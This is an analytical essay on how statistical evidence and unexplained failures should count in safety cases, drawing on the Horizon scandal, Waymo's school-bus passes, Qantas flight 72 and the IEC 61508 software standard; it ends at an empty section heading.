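The British Post Office runs many of its branches through self-employed subpostmasters. In 2000 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu later operated. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold more cash and stock than it did, the subpostmaster's contract required them to make up the shortfall. Many subpostmasters said that they had lost nothing and that Horizon was wrong. The Post Office blamed carelessness or crime, and prosecuted subpostmasters. According to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted because of faults in Horizon.

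Nearly 600 claimants eventually sued. The Post Office's expert witness was Robert Worden, a physicist with four decades in the software industry. In *Expert Report of Dr Robert Worden*, Worden (2018) called Horizon "a very robust system" and thought it very unlikely to cause significant shortfalls in branches. Part of his case was statistical. An average of 13,560 branches over 19 years had produced about 3 million monthly accounts, so a bug that had struck 16 times, which he modelled on a known one, had a 16 in 3 million chance of having struck a given account. The claimants' branches handled 37% as many transactions as the average branch, which reduced the chance to about two in a million. Horizon would have needed 50,000 bugs of this kind for there to be even a one in ten chance that one affected a given claimant's account in a given month. Worden argued that no commercial system could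 go live with that many, and that the claimants therefore could not credibly blame Horizon.

The judge, Fraser (2019), called this method "wholly flawed" in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. Worden's figure applied to an account picked at random, but the claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters. They had joined the case because they believed that bugs had caused shortfalls in their accounts.

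The bugs also did not affect branches at random. The Dalmellington bug appeared to affect only "outreach" branches, a small part of the network. *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal and the presumption of the dependability* (Christie, 2020), a former IT auditor's account of the case, describes how it worked. A subpostmaster was confirming the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze, so she pressed the key again. Each press recorded another £8,000, and the Post Office held her responsible for a discrepancy of £24,000. Another bug affected only foreign exchange transactions, so the risk from it was zero for a branch that sold no foreign currency and much higher than the network average for one that sold a lot.

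Fraser also doubted the count of 16. The Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system from 2010 until its discovery in 2015. By Worden's reasoning it was overwhelmingly unlikely to have affected any branch accounts in those years, but it had. Fraser thought Fujitsu used "user error" as a catch-all when investigating shortfalls and rarely ruled it out. An unexplained shortfall therefore tended to count against the subpostmaster instead of Horizon, which lowered the failure rate that Worden's argument relied on. Worden also appealed to Horizon's good record in service, although the trial had to establish what that record was. By then both experts accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

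Worden expected any money that small bugs took from branches to reappear somewhere else. The Post Office kept a suspense account for sums it could not attribute, and it could credit them to its profits after three years. Worden missed this point in a report he had read. Fraser thought that omission alone was enough to undermine Worden's evidence on the issue.

Even correct figures for the whole network would not have settled an individual claim. Fraser wrote that whether a bug caused a shortfall in one branch in one month does not depend on the millions of other accounts in which the bug never appeared. He compared Worden's analysis to saying that Horizon was "mostly right, most of the time". Christie adds that the same system can be good enough for one group of users and very bad for another. Horizon apparently let the Post Office manage its corporate accounts accurately enough, because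 the disputed sums were trivial at that scale, but those sums could ruin a subpostmaster.

### Once a shortfall has appeared

Invented numbers make Worden's mistake easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 of the 3 million accounts have a large shortfall that nobody can explain at first. Bugs caused 200 of the shortfalls, theft 400 and honest mistakes at the counter 400. Suppose also that the subpostmaster remembers the screen freezing during a cash delivery in half of the cases that bugs caused, and in one in twenty of the others.

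| Class of accounts | Number of accounts | Number with a shortfall caused by a bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All monthly accounts | 3,000,000 | 200 | 0.007% |
| Accounts with a large unexplained shortfall | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Those where the screen also froze | 140 | 100 | 71% |

A bug affects only one account in 15,000, but it is the most likely explanation for a shortfall that followed a frozen screen. A court cannot use the first row to decide who is to blame, because theft is rare too. Only one account in 7,500 has a large shortfall caused by theft, so Worden's reasoning would also clear nearly every thief. The court needs to know how common bugs are compared with the other possible causes of the shortfall. The millions of accounts without a shortfall are irrelevant to that comparison.

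The mathematician Jeremy Dawson makes the same point in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, where he compares Worden's argument to telling a jury that a murder defendant is almost certainly innocent because Britain has only one homicide a year per 100,000 people. Christie calculated that if Horizon made errors in two transactions per million and processed eight million a day, it would make sixteen errors a day. Anyone investigating one of those sixteen because it had gone wrong would be mistaken to put the chance of a system error at two in a million.

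Worden replied under cross-examination that the claimants had selected themselves years after their shortfalls occurred, and that joining a lawsuit could not have made Horizon "rain bugs on them" in the past. This is true, but evidence can change a probability without causing the event. Dawson's example is a pair of coins that have already landed. The chance that both are heads is a quarter. If somebody looks at one coin and reports that it is heads, the chance becomes a half, although looking did not change either coin.

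Worden also said that he should not assume the claimants were right about the cause, but he did not need to assume that. In the table, four out of five subpostmasters with an unexplained shortfall would be wrong to blame Horizon, yet the chance of a bug is still 3,000 times higher than in the first row.

Fraser went further and said he would have refused permission for any expert statistical evidence, since the court needed a technical examination of what had gone wrong. That seems right for this trial, because nobody had reliable figures for theft or for mistakes at the counter. With 20,000 thefts instead of 400, the middle row would have given about 1%. But the calculation also shows why technical evidence is so valuable, because a detail such as a frozen screen puts a case in a much smaller class, where the answer may be quite different.

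### The presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters on trial also faced a presumption, which courts in England and Wales still apply, that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the present rule in 1997, and the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 removed the old requirement.

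Most computer records are correct, and the presumption saves prosecutors from wasting time proving that every till and telephone exchange had worked. But people seldom dispute records at random. When a subpostmaster insists that a shortfall is not real, the record belongs to a class in which errors are more common, yet the presumption treats it like any other. It also leaves the accused to find evidence of a fault in logs and software that belong to someone else. An intermittent fault may not recur when an expert examines the system.

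Dawson quotes the judge Lord Hoffmann, who said in 1997 that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly. Dawson replies that nearly everyone who uses a mostly reliable system, including experts, sees it work, and only the few people it fails know otherwise. While he was reading about Horizon, a financial institution sent him over £18,000 that it had already paid into his bank account.

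In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* and said that the law had to evolve. That call for evidence has closed, but no new rule appears to have replaced the presumption. Going back to the old rule, section 69, may not be the answer either. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, told the government that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated, because criminal justice now uses AI systems whose outputs are uncertain.

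### Miles and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has a much better documented record than Horizon had. Its cars passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. By Waymo's own figures, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

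In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. On November 24, an NHTSA official wrote to Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 illegal passes and wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend its service.

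Waymo explained the cause in its December recall notice for 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

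The 100 million miles contain no evidence about this fault, because Waymo reached that total in July and the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which most cars received in mid-September. Engineers had changed a general prediction method, which made the cars drive worse in a situation that takes up very little of their driving time. A test that sampled miles at random would probably have missed the fault.

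Miles driven on the new software are not much more useful. At two million a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, which works out to one citation for every 1.5 million miles. Most of those miles contained no stopped school bus, so the cars had no chance to fail in this way. A parent wants to know how often a Waymo car waits when it meets a stopped school bus. Over the same mileage, 19 illegal passes would mean a failure rate of 9.5% if the cars in Austin had met 200 stopped buses, and under 0.1% if they had met 20,000. Waymo's recall notice doesn't give the number of encounters.

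Counting injuries doesn't supply the missing evidence. By the zero-failure formula, 12 illegal passes without a collision give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of such passes would result in a collision. The real figure is probably far lower because, as Waymo pointed out, the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians. But that estimate relies on the sensors working, and the 12 passes add little support for it.

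The Austin district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the final version. By early January the district's count was 20, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident on January 12, 2026 that had a different cause. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Repairing the August fault could not have prevented this. An assessor who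 wants to know whether the cars are safe around school buses has to count every illegal pass, whatever caused it.

The federal investigations were still open in late 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the…* (2026) adds that NHTSA closed its first investigation in favour of this one and is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

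NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after the update is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA had about a year afterwards to collect reports, with schools and journalists watching for incidents. The rate per encounter could therefore have fallen substantially even though most incidents came later. To tell whether it did, we would need the number of encounters in each period.

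### What the overall average is good for

Waymo's defenders can reply that the average over all driving measures total harm, which matters most. If the company's comparison is right, replacing its cars with human drivers would injure more pedestrians, whatever happens near school buses. Human drivers also make mistakes near school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on January 12, and Waymo says its updated cars do better than human drivers around school buses.

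The same reasoning applies to the prescription program that fails on micrograms. A pharmacy that chooses it over a rival that misreads 0.5% of all doses will make only a fifth as many mistakes. That would be the right choice if the mistakes were equally serious, but they would not be, since reading micrograms as milligrams multiplies the dose by a thousand. Any single decision that covers everyone should start from the number of failures weighted by their severity, and how the failures are distributed does not change that total.

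Looking at smaller classes also raises a statistical problem, because anyone who searches for a bad subgroup after the event will usually find one. Suppose a program fails at random on 1% of demands, and an analyst divides 10,000 results into 100 groups of 100, by postcode for example. The chance that at least one group will have a failure rate of 4% or more is about 84%, even though the probability of failure is the same in every postcode. An analyst who can define groups as narrowly as they like, such as red vans at 8:14 on a wet Tuesday, can put any failure in a group where the system has failed every time.

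The usual answer is to choose the classes before anyone sees the failures, and for reasons unrelated to the results. Such reasons can come from laws or contracts. Texas had a separate rule for stopped school buses long before the incidents in Austin, because children crossing the road are in unusual danger. Horizon's contracts made subpostmasters pay for shortfalls, so it was possible to see before the first dispute that the accuracy of accounts showing a shortfall would matter more than that of accounts in general. The agreed list of questions for the trial included whether Horizon was extremely unlikely to be "the cause of shortfalls in branches", but Worden's calculation began with all accounts.

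Fixed classes require more tests. To claim 99% success in each of 20 classes, with at most a 5% chance that any class below that standard passes, the tester needs 99.75% confidence in each one. That takes 597 tests without a failure per class, or 11,940 in total, compared with 299 for a claim about the overall average. If a class makes up 0.1% of use, collecting 597 demands from it at random would take about 597,000 draws, so in practice testers have to construct the cases deliberately. The results then don't measure how common the class is in service.

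Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, argues that any claim about frequencies depends on stating what counts as a repetition and what stays fixed between repetitions. If a forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies overall, that doesn't show that they match within a particular class. To claim that, the forecaster has to name the class, and it has to come up often enough to check. Lu is mainly concerned with systems whose actions affect the data they later receive, such as a recommendation program that changes what people see. Such a system can cause the profile to drift, and the earlier classes may no longer have the same rates.

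Nobody will list every important class in advance. A tester at the pharmacy, for example, probably wouldn't think of micrograms without a reason to. A class found after a failure is still worth taking seriously, but as a hypothesis to test on new data. The school-bus class has passed such a test. Even if the Atlanta incident was a hand-picked example, NHTSA had named the class by October 2025, and further incidents occurred in it after that. A class is also more credible when it has a known mechanism. Waymo's engineers could explain why a car would drive on past a school bus, whereas nobody could offer a similar explanation for an unlucky postcode.

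An assessor still has to choose between classes. A child getting off a school bus in Austin is a pedestrian, and Waymo's record with pedestrians is strong by its own count. The child is also a passenger leaving a stopped school bus, and the published evidence for that class consists of a few dozen incidents, with no count of how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have met. This narrower class is closer to the child's situation, but there is much less evidence about it. The pedestrian record alone doesn't show how safely the cars behave around stopped school buses, so an assessor who quotes only that record should at least ask Waymo for the missing count.

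## What an unexplained failure does to a safety case

Waymo's engineers traced most of the early illegal passes to one software release and could change the code, but sometimes nobody finds the cause of a failure. Suppose two shutdown systems for a chemical plant have each failed once in 10,000 realistic tests. In the first, engineers discover that the program ignores a temperature of exactly 100 degrees because a programmer typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". In the second, they repeat the failed test a thousand times, and the system works every time. Many engineers would be more reluctant to approve the second system, even though the failure rates are the same.

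One could defend reluctance to certify a system after an unexplained failure on the grounds that a safety case should explain why the system will not fail. A failure that nobody can explain shows that this explanation is incomplete, and whatever is missing may cause far more failures in service than it did in testing. Engineers also can't remove a fault they haven't found, so they can't repair the system and test it again.

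One could reply that the failure rate already includes every failure, explained or not. For both systems, one failure in 10,000 independent tests gives 95% confidence that the pfd is below about 1 in 2,100. Marking down the second system because its failure is unexplained therefore seems to count the same failure twice.

This reply is right as long as the tests match real use, but an unexplained failure is a reason to doubt that they do. The second system might fail whenever a certain kind of radio transmitter is on, and somebody might have used one near the test bench for a few seconds. If the plant ran such a transmitter all day, the system would never work there. Engineers who know about the 100-degree fault can look up how often the plant needs to shut down at exactly that temperature, but if they don't know about the transmitter, they can't check whether it was on as often in testing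 as it will be in service.

The tests could also overestimate the pfd in service, since the plant may have no transmitter. An unexplained failure therefore makes the pfd in service more uncertain, but not necessarily higher. An isolated failure can even strengthen a purely statistical case, because it rules out perfect correlation between the tests.

### Losing the claim to fault-freeness

A safety case can rest on an estimated failure rate without explaining why the system will not fail. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) distinguishes two approaches. In the statistical approach, assessors run the software in realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. In the "perfectionist" approach, they use inspections, systematic testing and formal proofs to become confident that it has no faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini thought that perfectionism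 prevailed in industry, often without anyone saying so. In their experience, people who approve life-critical software see an extra round of checking as a way to raise the chance that it has no dangerous faults, rather than to lower its failure rate.

A formula connects the two approaches. If *F* is the probability that the software has no faults, and *p* is its pfd if it does have some, the chance that it handles *n* demands without failing is

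*F* + (1 − *F*) · (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to three of Bertolino and Strigini's examples, with a pfd of one in 10 million for a faulty system.

| System | Demands over its lifetime | Chance of no failure if it certainly has faults | Chance of no failure if it is 90% likely to have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown system, 30 years | 60 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | 70% | 97% |
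| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | almost 0% | 90% |

A fault-free system never fails, so a single failure moves a system from the last column to the one before it, even if the assessor's estimate of *p* stays the same. This hardly matters for the reactor, which makes only 60 demands, but for the cars it removes the only reason to expect a lifetime without failures.

Any failure, explained or not, ends the claim that the system has no faults. If engineers can explain the failure and repair the fault, they can make a new claim about the new version, though 90% will be harder to justify because they missed a fault the first time. If they can't explain the failure, they can't repair the fault, so they have no new version to make a claim about.

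Many safety cases make no such claim. Bertolino and Strigini considered it plausible mainly for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for particular kinds of failure that a proof has excluded. Nobody could make it for a large language model. If a model's safety case claims only 99% success, an unexplained wrong answer doesn't contradict it.

When a failure disproves a claim that a system is fault-free, the damage to the safety case depends on what else the assessor believed. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults and can't justify any other statement about it. Under conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, one failure reduces the lower bound on the probability of future success to zero. Salako and Muhammad point out that no number of later successes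 can raise it. The failure rules out a fault-free system, and the assessor never said how often a faulty one would fail, so the least favourable prior makes it fail almost every time. Even a million successes can't shift belief away from this, because the prior contains no alternative.

More detailed beliefs improve the result. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor also gives a 9% probability to a pfd above zero but no higher than one in a million, and 0.9% to a pfd between one in a million and some limit *L*. If the system never fails, the lowest probability that it will handle the next 10,000 demands rises towards 100%. After one failure, that lowest probability can never exceed (1 − *L*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 90.5% if *L* is 1 in 100,000 and 0.0045% if *L* is 1 in 1,000. Under the least favourable prior, the systems in the 9% group are so close to perfect that the failure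 rules them out too.

Finding out how bad a system would be if it had faults is worthwhile even when it probably has none. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test could have revealed it.

### Testing again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that restarting the same test from zero after a repair, as assessors in nuclear power do, can be too lenient. Their example was a reactor protection system that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to have a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 1,000. With a flat prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. By the same reasoning, a system that fails on its first demand needs 6,634 further successes,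 and one that fails on its 1,000th needs 5,635. A fresh test of 4,602 demands is long enough only if the failure came on the 2,033rd demand or later.

Fresh starts also give a bad program repeated chances to pass. A program with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of passing such a test. If its developers kept changing it without improving it, it would be more likely than not to pass at least one of its first 69 tests.

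Littlewood and Wright preferred to state the requirement as a prediction about future demands, such as a 99% probability that the next 46 all succeed. If no failures occur, meeting this requirement takes 4,602 successful demands, the same number as the requirement on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). After one failure, the total rises to 9,229 demands, compared with 6,635 for the pfd requirement.

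| Failures so far | Total demands for the prediction, flat prior | Total demands for the prediction, conservative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With a flat prior, the prediction always requires a longer run of successes after a failure than before it. Even a system that failed on the last demand of its first test would need another 4,627 successes.

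The last column continues Salako and Muhammad's example of an assessor who gives probabilities for only three ranges of pfd, the highest of which starts at 1 in 10,000. One failure adds 12% to the total. If the highest range starts at 1 in 100,000 instead, one failure adds 55%. If it starts at 1 in 1,000, no number of successes is enough, because the lowest probability that the next 46 demands succeed can't rise above 0.999⁴⁶, or 95.5%. An assessor who chose the boundary after seeing the failure could get almost any of these answers, so the assessor has to choose it before testing.

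Littlewood and Wright gave no credit for the repair, so their totals are the same whether or not anyone has explained the failure. They gave none because some faults cause failures so rarely that removing them hardly improves reliability, and nobody knows how much a particular fault contributed. Their rules also make no allowance for a repair that introduces a new fault.

Explaining a failure allows the engineers to continue. The regulator in Littlewood and Wright's example would not accept a system with a known fault, however good its statistics, and some certification rules similarly require developers to find the causes of failures. Without an explanation, the engineers know that something is wrong but can't fix it, so under such a rule they can't proceed to a second test.

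Giving no credit seems too strict when an explanation identifies the inputs that cause the failure. If 1 in 10,000 shutdown demands at the chemical plant occurs at exactly 100 degrees, engineers know how much that fault contributed to the pfd and can check that the new program handles that temperature. They can't do either for the system with the unexplained failure.

### Qantas flight 72

Engineers can sometimes make a failure harmless without explaining it. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send false values. These units supply the other computers with data such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The false values came in short spikes among correct ones, and the unit marked the false air data as valid. Two minutes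 later, the flight control computers responded to false angles of attack by pushing the nose down. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

The investigators worked out why the computers acted on the false data. Normally, the computers averaged the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If one of these differed sharply from the other two units' values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next values. This filtered out a single spike, but if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers treated it as real.

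The investigators never found out why the unit produced spikes. Its processor had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, but they could not determine how, and the unit passed extensive tests. They judged it unlikely that the trigger was a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference. They had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck one of the chips.

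The ATSB knew of three occurrences of the failure in more than 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million hours. Only one of them had made an aircraft pitch down, in 28 million flight hours of A330s and the closely related A340s. The ATSB found this rate acceptable under the certification guidance for a "hazardous" event, which allowed at most about one in 10 million flight hours. However, a single event in 28 million hours gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.7 in 10 million, which is above that limit.

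The average rate also concealed the fact that two of the three occurrences involved the same unit, although more than 8,000 were in service. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, the chance of such a coincidence would have been less than 1 in 2,600. The ATSB concluded that this unit probably had a marginal hardware weakness. If it had run for about 16,000 hours, the average for all units, then it had failed about once every 8,000 hours, or about 5,000 times the overall rate. In this case, the unexplained failure was more serious than its share of the failure rate suggested, at least for anyone flying with that unit.

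The unit's first failure, in September 2006, caused a stream of false warnings but did not affect the flight path. Maintenance staff realigned and tested the unit, found no fault and returned it to service. The ATSB thought it was reasonable not to investigate further at the time, because equipment faults are not uncommon on modern aircraft and backup units usually prevent any effect on the flight. Investigating every unexplained failure as thoroughly as the one on flight 72 would be impractical.

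Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the problem. When a different unit began to produce spikes on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds, which removed the danger. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. The new version has no 1.2-second memory, and if a unit's angle of attack becomes inconsistent, the computers stop using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Northrop Grumman, which makes the units, made them better at detecting faulty transmissions.

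Airbus had assumed that the algorithm could cope with any problem in a single unit. The accident disproved this, and when Airbus reviewed how the computers handled other data from the units, it found further weaknesses. This supports the argument that an unexplained failure can reveal a larger gap in a safety case. But Airbus closed the gap without finding out why the unit had failed. The new safety argument needs only a description of the bad data and a reason to believe the aircraft can tolerate it. A company could similarly stop a language model from paying refunds above a fixed sum, regardless of why the model proposes them.

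The unknown cause still matters because the redesigned algorithm compares three units, and a cause that could disturb two of them at once might defeat it. The other two units worked normally throughout flight 72, which is some evidence that the cause acts on one unit at a time.

### Errors that call for an explanation

The investigators assumed that something had made the unit fail, even though they couldn't find the cause. People don't look for a special reason when somebody wins a lottery. The philosopher Martin Smith builds a theory of justified belief on this difference in *What Else Justification Could Be*. A ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has a 99.9999% probability of losing. But if it wins, there is nothing special to explain, because some ticket had to win and each was equally likely.

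Smith compares two people's evidence about a computer screen. The computer chooses its background colour at random, blue for 999,999 values out of a million and red for the other one. The owner knows these odds but hasn't looked at the screen, while Bruce has looked and seen blue but doesn't know the odds. Bruce is more likely to be wrong than the owner, because eyesight and lighting mislead people more than once in a million times. But if Bruce is wrong, something must have gone wrong, such as a hallucination or a strange light, whereas the owner would be wrong just because the red number came up. Smith argues that Bruce is therefore justified in believing that the screen is blue, while the owner is justified only in believing that it very probably is.

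Safety cases contain both test statistics and arguments that the system will work. A long record of successful tests can show that failures are rare, but the next failure may just be the one in 10,000. If a system fails despite a proof or a design argument that it wouldn't, there must be a mistake in the proof, in its assumptions or in the equipment. On this view, an unexplained failure matters more than its effect on the failure rate suggests, because it shows that a particular argument contains a mistake nobody has located.

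In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann objects that an exception can also call for explanation when the evidence is purely statistical. In his example, climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle, and we naturally want to know why the beetle is different. He agrees with Smith that a random draw that happens to pick the bark beetle needs no explanation.

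This objection seems right, and it also applies to test records. If a program reads 9,999 kinds of invoice correctly and fails on one, random sampling explains why the tester drew that kind but not why the program fails on it. An unexplained failure can therefore leave something to investigate even when the safety case was purely statistical.

Whether the need for an explanation should affect the decision to use a system is a separate question. A passenger would rather face a one in a billion chance of an inexplicable crash than a one in a thousand chance of a crash that investigators could explain. This preference fits the more traditional view that justification is a matter of sufficiently high probability, which McGlynn defends against Smith in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) explores accepting both a probabilistic conception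 of risk and one based on what is normal. In a safety case, engineers could give most weight to the probability of failure when deciding whether to rely on a system, and use Smith's distinction to help decide whether a failure has an explanation to look for.

### Failures of systems that sample their outputs

A language model that samples its answers is partly random by design. Smith observes that every possible sequence of 100 fair coin flips is equally normal, and none needs more explanation than another. Similarly, nobody needs to explain why a model gave a wrong answer on one run and not on the run before, but the probability of that answer may still need explaining.

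*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines a program whose results vary as correct on an input only if it always succeeds on that input. A model that gets a request wrong 1% of the time is therefore faulty on that request, even in the runs where it answers correctly. Even if its failures occur at random times, their frequency can still be unexplained.

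It is less clear what an explanation of that frequency would look like. Bertolino and Strigini note that even in ordinary software, engineers can't always identify the fault behind a failure, because many different changes to the program could stop it. They settle for calling the fault whatever the programmer decides to change, provided the change eliminates the problem. This definition helps less with a language model, because retraining might remove one wrong answer by altering millions of parameters without showing anyone where else to expect failures.

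An explanation is useful to a safety case if it lets engineers predict which other inputs are more likely to cause failure, and so estimate how often such inputs will occur in service. The 100-degree explanation did this for the shutdown system. "The model mishandles carried digits in long multiplication" would also do this, even if nobody can point to the part of the network responsible. "The model happened to sample the wrong word" may be true, but it doesn't help engineers predict which other inputs are more likely to cause failure.

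Sampling can also be the wrong explanation for a failure, as it would have been for the compiler error that affected Claude. Engineers can test for this if they know how often the model usually fails on that kind of request. If it normally fails on 1% of them and then fails on five of the next 100, they should look for another cause, because sampling alone would produce a result at least that bad only about once in 290 times. A developer who has never measured the usual rate can't tell whether a wrong answer was due to chance or was the first sign of a new fault.

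## What certification schemes accept as evidence

Assessors usually follow a published standard or a law when deciding how much a success rate or an explanation should count. For safety software, the main standards rely far more on how developers built the product than on how often it succeeds, and the new rules for AI systems contain hardly any numbers.

### Software under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the industrial standard that defines the safety integrity levels (SILs), treats hardware and software differently. Random hardware failures come from wear, corrosion and small differences in manufacturing. Engineers know roughly how often each type of component fails in these ways, so they can calculate a failure rate for a whole safety function. Systematic failures come from mistakes, for example in specification or design. All software faults count as systematic because software suffers no "corrosion,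 fatigue, or fungus" (Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The standard addresses systematic failures by prescribing development and checking methods, which become more demanding at higher SILs.

Suppose a plant needs a shutdown function at SIL 2, which means a pfd between 0.001 and 0.01. The function consists of a sensor, a computer and a valve, and engineers estimate that random hardware faults give these parts pfds of 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.004. The total of 0.0065 is within the band. The software's developers have to follow the methods for SIL 2, and the calculation then treats the software as if it never failed. If it really failed on one demand in a hundred, the function's pfd would be about 0.016, which is only SIL 1, but the engineers would still calculate 0.0065.

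"SIL 3 software" usually means software whose developers used the methods for a SIL 3 function. It does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The standard recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating SIL 4 software, but most of the evidence concerns the development process.

Evidence that developers followed a particular process would be more convincing if the process reliably produced a known failure rate. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) wrote that nobody had ever shown a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. The best results he knew of came from the company Praxis, which had reached 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code on a smart-card project in 1999 and comparable or lower rates since. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines still has about four defects,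 and a count of defects does not give a failure rate, because one defect may cause failures daily and another never. Ladkin had a higher opinion of mathematical methods, which demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error. But he didn't think any method could support claims of extremely low failure rates, and he advised developers to stop making them.

### Credit for past use

The main exception is Annex D in Part 7 of the standard, which offers guidance rather than requirements. It describes how a long record of use without failures could qualify existing software for a SIL. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures.

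| Level | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Clean hours for 95% confidence (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the zero-failure formula to the lowest failure rate in each band. A tenth as many demands would be enough to show only that a system is within the band. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a commentary on the annex, lists these smaller figures. The larger figures leave a useful margin. In the Klotz model, if failures come in bursts of ten on average, a tester who wants 95% confidence in the upper limit of a band needs about ten times as many failure-free demands, which is almost exactly the number the annex gives.

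One copy of a program would take 342 years to accumulate three million hours of operation, but 10,000 copies running at once would take less than two weeks. Service history therefore appeals to companies that want to use widely sold or open-source software in safety-critical products. Daniels and Tudor report pressure from industry to accept such software on that basis.

The record counts as evidence only if it meets the same conditions as a clean test run and the hardware stays unchanged. The statistical model treats the software's runs as *Bernoulli trials*, meaning that each run succeeds or fails independently of the others, with the same probability of success.

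Daniels and Tudor think most software breaks this last assumption. In one of their examples, a program adds one on every run to a counter that can't go above 65,535. It gives 65,535 correct results, and the next one is wrong. By the annex's figures, those correct results are more than enough for SIL 3 at 99% confidence.

If the counter restarts from zero and the program keeps running, its average failure rate is about 1 in 65,500, so the SIL 3 claim is true. The record would still be a badly misleading guide to the next demand. If a customer started a thousand copies together and gave them equal work, they would all fail at about the same time.

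Their leap-year example raises a more serious problem for the annex. A program with a fault that appears only on February 29, started on March 1, 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of February 28, 2020. A hundred copies would have collected 3.5 million hours without failure, enough for SIL 1 in continuous use, and all of them would have failed the next day. The annex counts each copy's hours as new evidence, even though all hundred copies would have run through the same dates. Adding up short runs is no better, because a million copies that each run for an hour provide no evidence about how the program behaves in its second hour.

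Daniels and Tudor also point out that defects cluster inside programs. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects. An engineer who finds a defect should therefore expect more in the same component, but a count of failures doesn't record where the faults were.

### The defence of the statistical model

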